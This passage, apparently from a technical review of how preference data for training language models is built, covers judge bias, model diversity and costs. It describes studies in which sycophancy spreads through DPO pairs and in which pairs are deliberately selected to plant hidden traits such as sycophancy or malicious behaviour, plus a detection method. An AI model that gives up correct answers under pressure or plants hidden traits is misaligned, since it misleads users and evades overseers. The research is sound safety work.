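When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, so they did not favour these students because they recognized them. However, a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time, so each teacher had left clear traces in its student's answers. In a later test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers before judging. Removing the style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, removing the format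 lowered it to 9.8, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2. The drop from removing the format gives a rough estimate of the judges' format bias, at least for this pair. Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on questions without a single right answer.

Teachers' preference labels leaked much less than their text. Li and colleagues trained a student model on human-written examples, sampled two answers to each prompt from it, and used each teacher's choices for DPO. The leakage score was 5.2 per cent. They attribute this to the training method, arguing that pairwise training memorizes less than SFT. But the teachers also contributed much less to the DPO experiment, where they only labelled the student's own answers, than to the SFT experiment, where they wrote all the text. Testing DPO with teacher-written responses would separate the two explanations and would also be the relevant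 test for revision pairs.

For a model like Zephyr, with GPT-4 as both teacher and judge, a score of 5 per cent would be a moderate advantage, enough to turn an even contest into roughly 53 to 47. Zephyr's SFT also used dialogues generated by an OpenAI model, so its real advantage may have been larger.

The evidence from public leaderboards is limited. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked on average 1.33 places higher there than on a leaderboard based on human votes.

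Fixing the judge is harder than fixing the student's data. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student related to GPT-4. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring the related student was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the rival. The gap was 18.3 points with a debiasing prompt and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned before its verdict. Paraphrasing the answers gave a gap of 18.7, even though rewriting had worked well in the other test. Only adjusting the scores using a held-out set had a large effect, lowering the gap to 7.3. Using an unrelated judge is simpler where one is available.

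### Sycophancy from source-ordered pairs

Ranking by source avoids the judge's biases, but it can pass on a fault that neither source shows in the training data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 messages, such as a flat statement that the answer was wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that the model then changed to a wrong one.

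The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate rose from 12 per cent after SFT to 32 per cent after DPO. About half of its DPO pairs placed a response from Qwen3 32B above one from Qwen3 0.6B, and a judge choosing among responses from many models produced most of the rest. Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on each part separately. Training on the source-ordered pairs raised the rate to 35 per cent, while training on the judged pairs produced less than half of the original increase.

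Qwen3 32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B in this test. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, making the small model's responses the chosen ones, the student's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the labels alone caused the difference.

The pairs look harmless. Conversations with several turns make up only 4 per cent of the full dataset, and a search found just 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact. The chosen response does not give in to a false claim in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect, which suggests that the signal is weak in any one pair but present across the whole dataset.

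Blank and colleagues then generated new responses with 15 pairs of models, each pair from a single family, and trained a student on each pair's responses. The logarithm of the chosen source's sycophancy rate divided by the rejected source's, $\log(s_C/s_R)$, accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates. They chose this quantity because the reward that best explains such labels is the logarithm of the chosen source's probability for a response divided by the rejected source's, as in Pukdee and colleagues' formula for best-of-N pairs. A behaviour much more common in the chosen source therefore earns a high reward, even if it is fairly rare in both.

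Ordinary responses are only an approximate guide to behaviour under pressure, since hardly any training prompts contain an objection. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so a high ratio usually came with a large difference in size. Some of the correlation may reflect that difference rather than sycophancy.

The effect extended beyond DPO and Olmo 3. Six other preference losses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast with the rejected responses contributes to the effect. DPO on Tülu 3's original judged pairs slightly lowered its sycophancy, but retraining it on the same prompts with Qwen3 32B's responses ranked above Qwen3 0.6B's raised sycophancy to more than double its rate after SFT.

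This is a problem for source-based construction, because ranking Qwen3 32B above Qwen3 0.6B also gave the best DPO student in Melikidze and colleagues' comparison. Their four benchmarks would not have detected the problem. Reversing the labels would not help, because it would teach the student to prefer a very weak model's answers. Before generating any pairs, a developer can easily measure both sources on the behaviours that matter and avoid combinations in which the chosen source is far worse.

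### Traits in data that does not mention them

A teacher can also pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning, as Cloud and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The teacher has a system prompt saying that it loves cats, for example, and continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers. A student trained by SFT on the remaining lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before.

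Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that ordinary preference pairs can do the same. They take an existing dataset and a system prompt $s$ that describes the target trait, and score each pair by how much the prompt strengthens a model's preference for the chosen response:

$$\big[\log p(y_c \mid s) - \log p(y_r \mid s)\big] - \big[\log p(y_c) - \log p(y_r)\big]$$

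The student trains on only the highest-scoring pairs, without the system prompt. When that prompt was an instruction to answer in Spanish, the student answered in Spanish even though its training data contained no Spanish.

Their explanation is that a language model's log-probabilities behave roughly like products of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the response. Training on a response moves the model a little way along that response's vector. Most responses have content unrelated to the target trait, but nearly all their vectors point slightly towards it or away from it. Suppose each selected pair moves the model towards the trait by 2 per cent of the pair's typical random movement, and count that random movement as one unit. Over 25,000 pairs, the movements towards the trait add up to 500 units, while the random movements partly cancel and add up to about 158 (the square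 root of 25,000).

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method with a 1-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000, once for sycophancy and once for malicious behaviour. DPO on the selected pairs increased the target trait in all five student models they tested, four of which were unrelated to the selecting model. Pairs picked at random did not have the same effect.

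Such a selection is a deliberate attack, because it keeps about 3 per cent of a large dataset, chosen for its hidden effect. Blank and colleagues also tried it on Olmo 3's source-ordered pairs, but the resulting students were hardly more sycophantic than those trained on random subsets. Sycophancy was already spread throughout those pairs, so the selection could do little to concentrate it.

A judge might also pass on a hidden trait through its labels alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased student write five number lists for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model. It scored each list by how much more probable the list became when a system prompt told the judge to love a certain animal. The highest-scoring list became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. They trained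 one student with DPO on these pairs and another with the labels swapped, then asked both to pick a favourite from five animals.

The first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 82 per cent of questions for cats and 96 per cent for lions, but only 52 per cent for pandas, where chance would give 50. Picking the best and worst of five lists selects one of 20 possible pairs, which is about 4.3 bits, so Magistrali and colleagues understate the channel's capacity when they describe it as one bit per pair.

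Real judges usually answer in text, and tests of text answers gave weak and inconsistent results. When the same model stated which of two lists it preferred, the figures were 0, 12 and 34 per cent, so the preference moved in the wrong direction. A judge trained on a biased teacher's data did better for lions (84 per cent) and pandas (62 per cent) but still failed for cats (2 per cent). So far there is little evidence that an ordinary judge passes on hidden preferences this way.

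Magistrali and colleagues also ran a second round, in which the trained students wrote new lists for the judge. The difference between normal and swapped labels grew by 42 to 65 per cent with SFT, but shrank for all three animals with DPO. Repeated rounds can enlarge a bias, but don't always.

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning through number lists is a robust effect. Researchers usually train the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on lists from a teacher model biased towards wolves, it named them in 50.4 per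 cent when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9 per cent when the test used none.

Data can carry a teacher's trait even when a student trained on it doesn't show that trait. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from number lists that had no effect on a student, and small changes to the training then produced the effect. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports a similar gap for a teacher that favours certain answer letters. One student, Phi-3-medium, acquired an internal representation of the bias without acting on it. A test for the teacher's exact trait can also miss a change because students may pick up a related trait, as Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*.

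Hu and colleagues therefore look for hidden traits in the data before training. Their method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that lowers the training loss on the dataset without changing the model's weights. It first learns the prompt as a string of numbers, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that lower the loss most. The resulting instruction is readable and roughly imitates the effect of training on the data. On number lists from teachers that favored a particular animal, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while standard prompt-search methods never did.

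SALVE also worked on the selected preference pairs. One run on the malicious set produced an instruction to act as a malevolent AI that inflicts suffering, while random pairs almost always gave bland prompts. Individual runs were less reliable on the sycophancy set, where one produced only a friendly offer to recommend a film. A single prompt can describe only the most obvious effects of a dataset, and Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on data they had built to contain a hidden trait. Olmo 3's source-ordered pairs, where nobody planted the sycophancy, would be a harder and more useful test.

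## One teacher or several

In their survey, Cao and colleagues justify source-based methods by arguing that learning preferences from a single model "may lack diversity and amplify bias". They add that a student with several teachers is less likely to overfit to any one teacher's biases. This is plausible, but more than one part of preference training can lack diversity, and adding teachers to one part may do nothing for the others.

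One or two models may write all the responses, or one judge may supply all the labels. The student may also end up giving much the same answer each time someone asks it a question. The survey cites UltraFeedback as an example of using multiple teachers. Its responses come from 17 models, but GPT-4 is the only judge, so its preferences affect every label. In the recipe from the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the student writes all the responses and one judge labels them. Delta-learning pairs rank a larger model's response above a smaller one's, so they need two writers and no judge.

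### One pair of writers against many

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether two writers are enough. They started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from a larger and a smaller model of the same family, always choosing the larger model's response. They built five such datasets:

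- Qwen3 4B over 0.6B
- Qwen3 32B over 0.6B
- OLMo 2 32B over 1B
- OLMo 2 7B over 1B
- Gemma 2 27B over 9B

The main students were six finished chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each trained for 1,000 steps with a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by response length. Curci and colleagues tested them on TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (science questions), IFEval, MATH-500 and GSM8K (mathematics problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming problems).

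The original judged data raised the average score of all six students, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Data that ranked Qwen3 4B's responses above Qwen3 0.6B's did worse for every student. It raised three students' averages and lowered the other three, in one case by 3 points.

Curci and colleagues then trained four of the students on the other pairs and on two mixtures that also used no judge. The first mixture used seven of the models already in use. One of the three largest wrote each chosen response, and one of the other four wrote each rejected response. The second mixture used nine models from several families. Size doesn't predict quality across families, so the researchers sorted these models into three tiers by their results on IFEval, GSM8K and MBPP. Middle-tier models wrote the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others. The table gives changes in average score, in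 points.

| Student | One pair (mean of five) | Seven writers | Nine writers | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 2.54 |

Increasing the number of writers from one pair to nine closed, on average, just over a quarter of the gap to the judged data. The judge probably accounts for much of the rest, though the original data also came from a different pool of models.

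The gain from nine writers is also uneven. Most of it came from IFEval, where scores rose by 2.3 to 9.1 points. On the other six benchmarks, nine writers did better than the average single pair for two students and worse for the other two. The best single pair beat the nine-writer mixture for Qwen1.5 4B (0.98) and Mistral 7B (0.80), but a developer would not know in advance which pair was best.

### Why two writers make a shortcut easy

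Curci and colleagues attribute the weak results to habits that distinguish one writer from the other. Suppose a superficial feature, such as bullet points, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen source's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected source's. Someone who guesses the chosen response from this feature alone, and tosses a coin when both responses or neither have it, is right with probability

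$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the shares are 80 and 30 per cent, the guess is right 75 per cent of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower this figure, because the same two models write every pair.

An average over all prompts can hide a difference in style between sources. The chosen source might use bullet points 60 percentage points more often on mathematics prompts and 60 points less often on coding prompts. If there are equal numbers of each, the overall gap is zero. But the student receives the prompt too, so it can learn to prefer bullet points for mathematics and avoid them for code, and each rule is right 80 per cent of the time.

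With several pairs of models, differences in style partly cancel, since the answer with more bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. Adding more models doesn't remove the traits that better models share. If stronger models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label even in a large pool.

The data fit this account fairly well. The chosen response was longer in 55 per cent of the original judged pairs, but in about 82 per cent of the Qwen3 pairs and 87 per cent of the Gemma pairs. The responses in the OLMo 2 pairs were almost equal in length, yet these pairs did little better, so length can't be the only cause. For one OLMo 2 pair, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of the responses to GSM8K problems. It scored a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83 per cent of the time. For a second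 pair, which they picked as an extreme case, it did so 100 per cent of the time.

Students also learned to rank the single-source pairs much more accurately than the judged pairs, but gained less on the benchmarks. A shortcut would explain both results, but the difference in accuracy could also come from a wide quality gap, which makes pairs easy to rank, or from errors in the judge's labels, which a student can't easily fit. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so their evidence for the shortcut is indirect.

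These results rule out some explanations for why source order works in some experiments and not in others. A shared family isn't enough, since all five pairs came from within one family and still did badly. Using a student with no earlier preference training isn't enough either. OLMo 2 1B, which had only been through SFT, gained 4.8 points on four benchmarks from the judged data and lost 0.1 on average from the single pairs.

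Melikidze and colleagues got their best DPO student by preferring Qwen3 32B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's, but the same pairing raised OLMo 2 1B's average by only 0.7 points in Curci and colleagues' tests. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference, since much of Melikidze and colleagues' gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which Curci and colleagues did not use. The strength of training may also matter. Learning rates that suited the judged data often damaged students trained on a single model pair, so Curci and colleagues added much lower rates to their search. A student trained at a very low rate hardly changes, which may explain why so many of the single-pair results are close to zero.

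### Safety results against mixing writers

The main evidence against using more writers comes from *More is Less* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained six student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, first by SFT on general and safety data, then by DPO on pairs built in different ways from the same 10,000 prompts.

With general prompts from UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56 and 58 per cent on five benchmarks, whatever the source of the preference pairs. But these benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, which preference training changes little, so the near-equal scores are weak evidence that the datasets are equally good.

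The differences were large on safety prompts. Wang and colleagues gave each student 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5, counting a request as answered only if the response got a 5. The table shows the share of requests that students answered, so lower is better.

| How the pairs were made | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of six students |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own responses, ranked by a reward model | 0.16 | 0.14 |
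| Responses from all 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Responses from the six small models, ranked by a reward model | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Larger open models' responses over the student's | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o's responses over the student's | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Responses that people had chosen, over the student's | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Pairs made from the student's own responses gave the lowest share of requests answered for all six students. With only 100 requests, each share has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, Qwen2-7B answered 27 per cent of requests after training on its own responses and 30 per cent after training on the full pool. But the direction was the same for every student, and a repeat with prompts from HH-RLHF gave a similar pattern.

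On a cruder measure, which looks only for stock phrases of refusal, the 11-model pool instead did as well as the student's own responses or better for all six students. GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence because they are based on the whole response, but the harm from pooling is less certain than the harm from always ranking another source above the student.

In the three worst datasets, the student's response was always the rejected one. He et al. had found the same arrangement harmful on general benchmarks. When a reward model ranks the pool, any model's response can be chosen or rejected. The 11-model pool led to safer students on average than the six-model pool, so the harm does not simply grow with the number of models writing responses. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Always preferring one source over another did badly in both, and Curci et al.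 never tested pairs made from the student's own responses.

### How easily a classifier can separate the pairs

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by training a linear classifier, which scores a text by a weighted sum of its features, to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the student wrote the rejected ones, nearly all the chosen responses scored close to 1 and the rejected ones close to 0. When the student wrote both, the scores overlapped considerably. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few training steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declined slowly on the pairs written entirely by the student.

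Across the six students and seven datasets, students answered the highest shares of harmful requests after training on the pairs that were easiest to separate. They answered the lowest shares after training on pairs of moderate difficulty. Pairs that the classifier could hardly separate led to somewhat worse results than those of moderate difficulty, perhaps because their labels had little consistent connection with safety. A developer can measure separability before training, as with DCRM. However, this doesn't show what the classifier has learned, because a perfect safety dataset, with a refusal ranked above a harmful answer in every pair, would also be easy to separate.

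Wang and colleagues tried to remove three possible shortcuts from a dataset that ranked human-chosen responses above the student's. The student trained on the unmodified pairs answered 51 per cent of the harmful requests.

| Change to the pairs | Requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| Matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses | 49 |
| Removed stray markers and list symbols | 60 |
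| Kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt | 53 |

None of these changes clearly helped, but Wang and colleagues tested each one separately, so the student could still have used one of the remaining differences. Another possible explanation doesn't involve a superficial shortcut. The students had already been through SFT on safety data, so some of their own responses were presumably refusals. Training that always pushes a student away from its own responses also pushes it away from those refusals. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it is unclear whether larger students would be affected in the same way.

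### The student's range after training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety a model loses at each stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and compared how much the outputs to each prompt differed in meaning. The table gives each change as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

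| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Think version learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT checkpoint, and training it on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models, restored roughly 40 per cent of the lost variety. Another version, trained from the pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, without teacher-written responses, kept 93 per cent of the variety. This suggests that SFT on text from a few teachers makes a student's output less varied, but the datasets also differed in content and format, so the number of teachers may not be the main cause.

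More varied sources of preference pairs did not preserve the student's variety during DPO. Most of Think's DPO pairs followed the delta-learning recipe, while Instruct's also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. DPO removed over a third of Instruct's remaining variety but only about a tenth of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues reason that Think lost less because it had little variety left.

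Some of the loss of variety is desirable, because some of a pretrained model's varied answers are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss remained on the programming problems in MBPP and 83 per cent remained on IFEval, so on IFEval the student had mostly lost acceptable ways to respond. A judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97 per cent of the time, but the trained models' stories for any one prompt were much more alike in content. Their wording was more varied, so counting distinct words and phrases would have missed the change.

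Preference training doesn't always have this effect. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models start out more varied than the target data, and SFT can bring a model closer to the target whether it starts out too varied or not varied enough. The stage at which models lose the most variety also differs between model families. A developer who wants a varied student therefore needs to check how varied the chosen responses to each prompt are, as well as how many models wrote them.

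### How alike the teachers already are

Adding teachers can broaden the data only if the teachers differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They measured the similarity of answers with sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Two answers with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

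These figures look less striking beside a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated questions as their reference, and these score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, because such answers share a topic and often a format. The lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found is therefore about what two answers with different ideas would score.

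Some of the sameness is real, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so a developer may be able to get more varied responses from one model before paying for a second. Neither study collected answers from people, so it isn't known how much more varied those would have been.

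Models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, which is worrying for anyone assembling a group of strong teachers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

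Similarity between models affects both judging and teaching. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy, so self-preference extends beyond a judge's own family. In a separate experiment with 12 pairs of models, a strong student trained on a weaker model's labels gained more on tasks where the two models' answers differed more. One teacher that differs from the student may therefore be more useful than several that resemble it. However, the experiment used labels for ordinary tasks, and nobody seems to have repeated it with preference pairs.

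### Panels of judges

To reduce labelling errors, a developer can have several judges vote on each pair. Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently. All three are right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.384$, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the judges always err on the same pairs, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge.

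Real judges fall between these cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. In the example, three judges would have this correlation if they cast identical votes on 56 per cent of the pairs and voted independently on the rest. Their majority would be right about 84 per cent of the time, so they would lose more than half of the possible gain.

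A common way to summarize this is the effective number of independent judges. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For the three frontier judges, this gives 1.4 independent judges. For ten judges based on five small open models, with a correlation of 0.21, it gives 3.5. The value can't exceed $1/\rho$ however large $n$ is, so at a correlation of 0.56, any number of judges would be worth at most 1.8 independent ones. The formula describes how much information the votes contain but doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

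Hossain and colleagues measured that accuracy directly on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2 and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The figures are percentages.

| Panel | Average judge, RewardBench 2 | Majority, RewardBench 2 | Average judge, safety | Majority, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92 | 93.3 | 71 | 68.0 |
| Five small open models | 66 | 70.5 | 65 | 69.0 |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78 | 91.5 | 67 | 71.3 |

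Three independent judges with 92 per cent accuracy would reach about 98 per cent by majority vote. The frontier panel reached 93.3 per cent, barely more than its members did alone, and on the safety pairs it did worse than its average member. Adding small models to a group of frontier judges helped on the safety pairs because the two groups made different mistakes. On RewardBench 2, the mixed panel was less accurate than the three frontier judges.

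How worthwhile a panel seems depends on which single judge it is compared with. Earlier work reported that panels of small models beat single large judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared a panel of nine judges from seven model families with its best member. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, the panel was right 92.7 per cent of the time and the best judge 95.5 per cent. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the panel scored 72.0, the best judge 71.8 and the average judge 67.5. A panel can therefore protect a developer who doesn't know which judge is best from choosing a weak one, but a few hundred pairs with trusted labels could identify a good judge and make most of the panel unnecessary.

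Picking judges from different developers helped only a little in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the judges came from different families. Having the judges reason before answering made their errors more alike.

Unanimous votes are also less reliable than they look. On the sentence questions, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9 per cent of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors are probably matters of opinion. Even so, a developer who keeps only the pairs on which every judge agrees can expect some wrong labels.

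These experiments measured label accuracy but did not train students on the labels. Tao and Li's results with a tiny judge suggest that raising label accuracy by one or two points may hardly help a student. A panel is probably more useful against a bias that only one judge has. If one judge in three favours responses in its own style, it can decide the result only when the other two disagree. But if all three prefer longer answers, the majority will prefer them too.

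## Costs and mixed recipes in recent open models

A panel of three judges needs three times as many calls as a single judge, and judging can cost far more than generating the responses. The table gives typical numbers for one prompt. The counts of scored responses for pools of models and for large-over-small pairs come from Melikidze and colleagues, who used a pool of 30 models.

| How the pair is made | Responses generated | Responses a judge scores | Tied to one student |
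|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores the student's own responses | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Judge scores four responses from a pool | 4 | 4 | No |
| Judge scores the whole pool, best over worst | 30 | 30 | No |
| Active selection from the whole pool | 30 | 2 | No |
| Reviser rewrites the student's answer | 2 | 0, or 2 with a check | Yes |
| Larger model over smaller model | 2 | 0 | No |

Active selection saves on scoring but not on writing, since all 30 models still answer every prompt.

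Revising is the hardest task, because the reviser must write a better answer than the student did. A judge only has to recognize a better answer, and the larger model in a large-over-small pair can be roughly as good as the student.

### What the labels and responses cost

Labelling Tülu 3's preference data with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, according to Geng and colleagues. That is about 3.7 cents for each of the 271,000 prompts. Ranking the responses by the size of the model that wrote them eliminates this cost. Geng and colleagues also used much smaller models to write the responses, which cut the compute for generation to about 6 per cent of the original.

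The second saving, in generation, depends on the models. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 use Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B instead of Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. For responses of equal length, the newer pair needs about seven times as much compute, which removes much of that saving.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) itemize the cost of judged pairs. Generating the conversations and two candidate responses for each with an 8-billion-parameter model cost $15.56. Judging the 105,882 pairs that survived filtering cost $1,052.67, or almost 99 per cent of the total, mostly because the judge, Qwen3 32B, voted 32 times on each pair. One vote per pair would have cost about $33, and one vote for each order of the two responses about $66.

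Whether $10,000 is a lot depends on the project's other costs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training its 32-billion-parameter Think model at $2.75 million, counting 56 days on 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. About nine of those days, or some $440,000, went on SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Labels at Tülu 3's price would add roughly 2 per cent to that $440,000. At the same GPU rate, a Zephyr training run would cost only about $64 to $128, so a small team can easily spend more on labels than on training.

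### Reusing pairs for another student

Pairs that contain the student's own text become off-policy as soon as the developer changes the student. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes sampling and scoring new responses for each SFT model for this reason. Revision pairs have the same drawback, since the rejected response comes from the student.

Reusing another model's preference pairs can still work. The Allen Institute for AI built the 378,301 pairs for OLMo 2 1B on-policy for its own SFT model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that this makes them off-policy for every other student. Curci and colleagues trained six other students on these pairs, and all six improved. They did not build on-policy pairs for those students, so it is unclear how much better such pairs would have been.

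### Olmo 3's pairs for reasoning

The Allen Institute built one preference dataset for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and another for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

For the Think version, Ettinger and colleagues could not easily use a judge with a large pool of models, because few open models showed their reasoning. Instead, they collected 200,000 prompts and had Qwen3 32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both in thinking mode. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and removed those in which the model identified itself. They left the rejected responses unfiltered, since a bad one might still provide a useful contrast.

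The rejected responses made a clear difference. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered this to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the chosen responses were weaker than the SFT data the model had already seen. The teacher, Qwen3 32B, averages 83.2, so imitation can fail even when the teacher is much better than the student. However, DPO lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2.

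The benefit lasted through the next stage, reinforcement learning, which brought the SFT model to 71.9 and the DPO model to 74.1 in a single comparison.

### Olmo 3's pairs for direct answers

The Instruct dataset has 259,922 prompts. The large-over-small half of its pairs follows the Think recipe with thinking mode switched off.

For the judged pairs, Ettinger and colleagues first updated the UltraFeedback-style method used for OLMo 2's data, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the responses. The new data gave no gain over the old. They suspect that nearly all the new models were so capable that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed.

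To widen the quality gap, they included responses from weaker models in every set of candidates and always used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. The table shows the effect of each change on a 7-billion-parameter student. The second column of scores leaves out AlpacaEval 2, which accounts for much of the variation.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average of nine benchmarks | Without AlpacaEval 2 | MATH | BigBenchHard | IFEval |
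|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 55.4 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 | 58.1 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 84.5 |
| Newer judge and pool | 55.4 | 56.4 | 72.2 | 51.2 | 80.8 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 57.8 | 71.6 | 50.4 | 81.9 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 58.7 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B only | 57.6 | 59.0 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 |
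| Judged and large-over-small pairs together | 60.4 | 61.7 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 |

The newer judge and pool raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.2 with the old data to 47.5, but the student did nearly two points worse on average on the other eight benchmarks. The two changes reversed this loss, though the improved judged pairs beat the old data by less than a point when AlpacaEval 2 is excluded.

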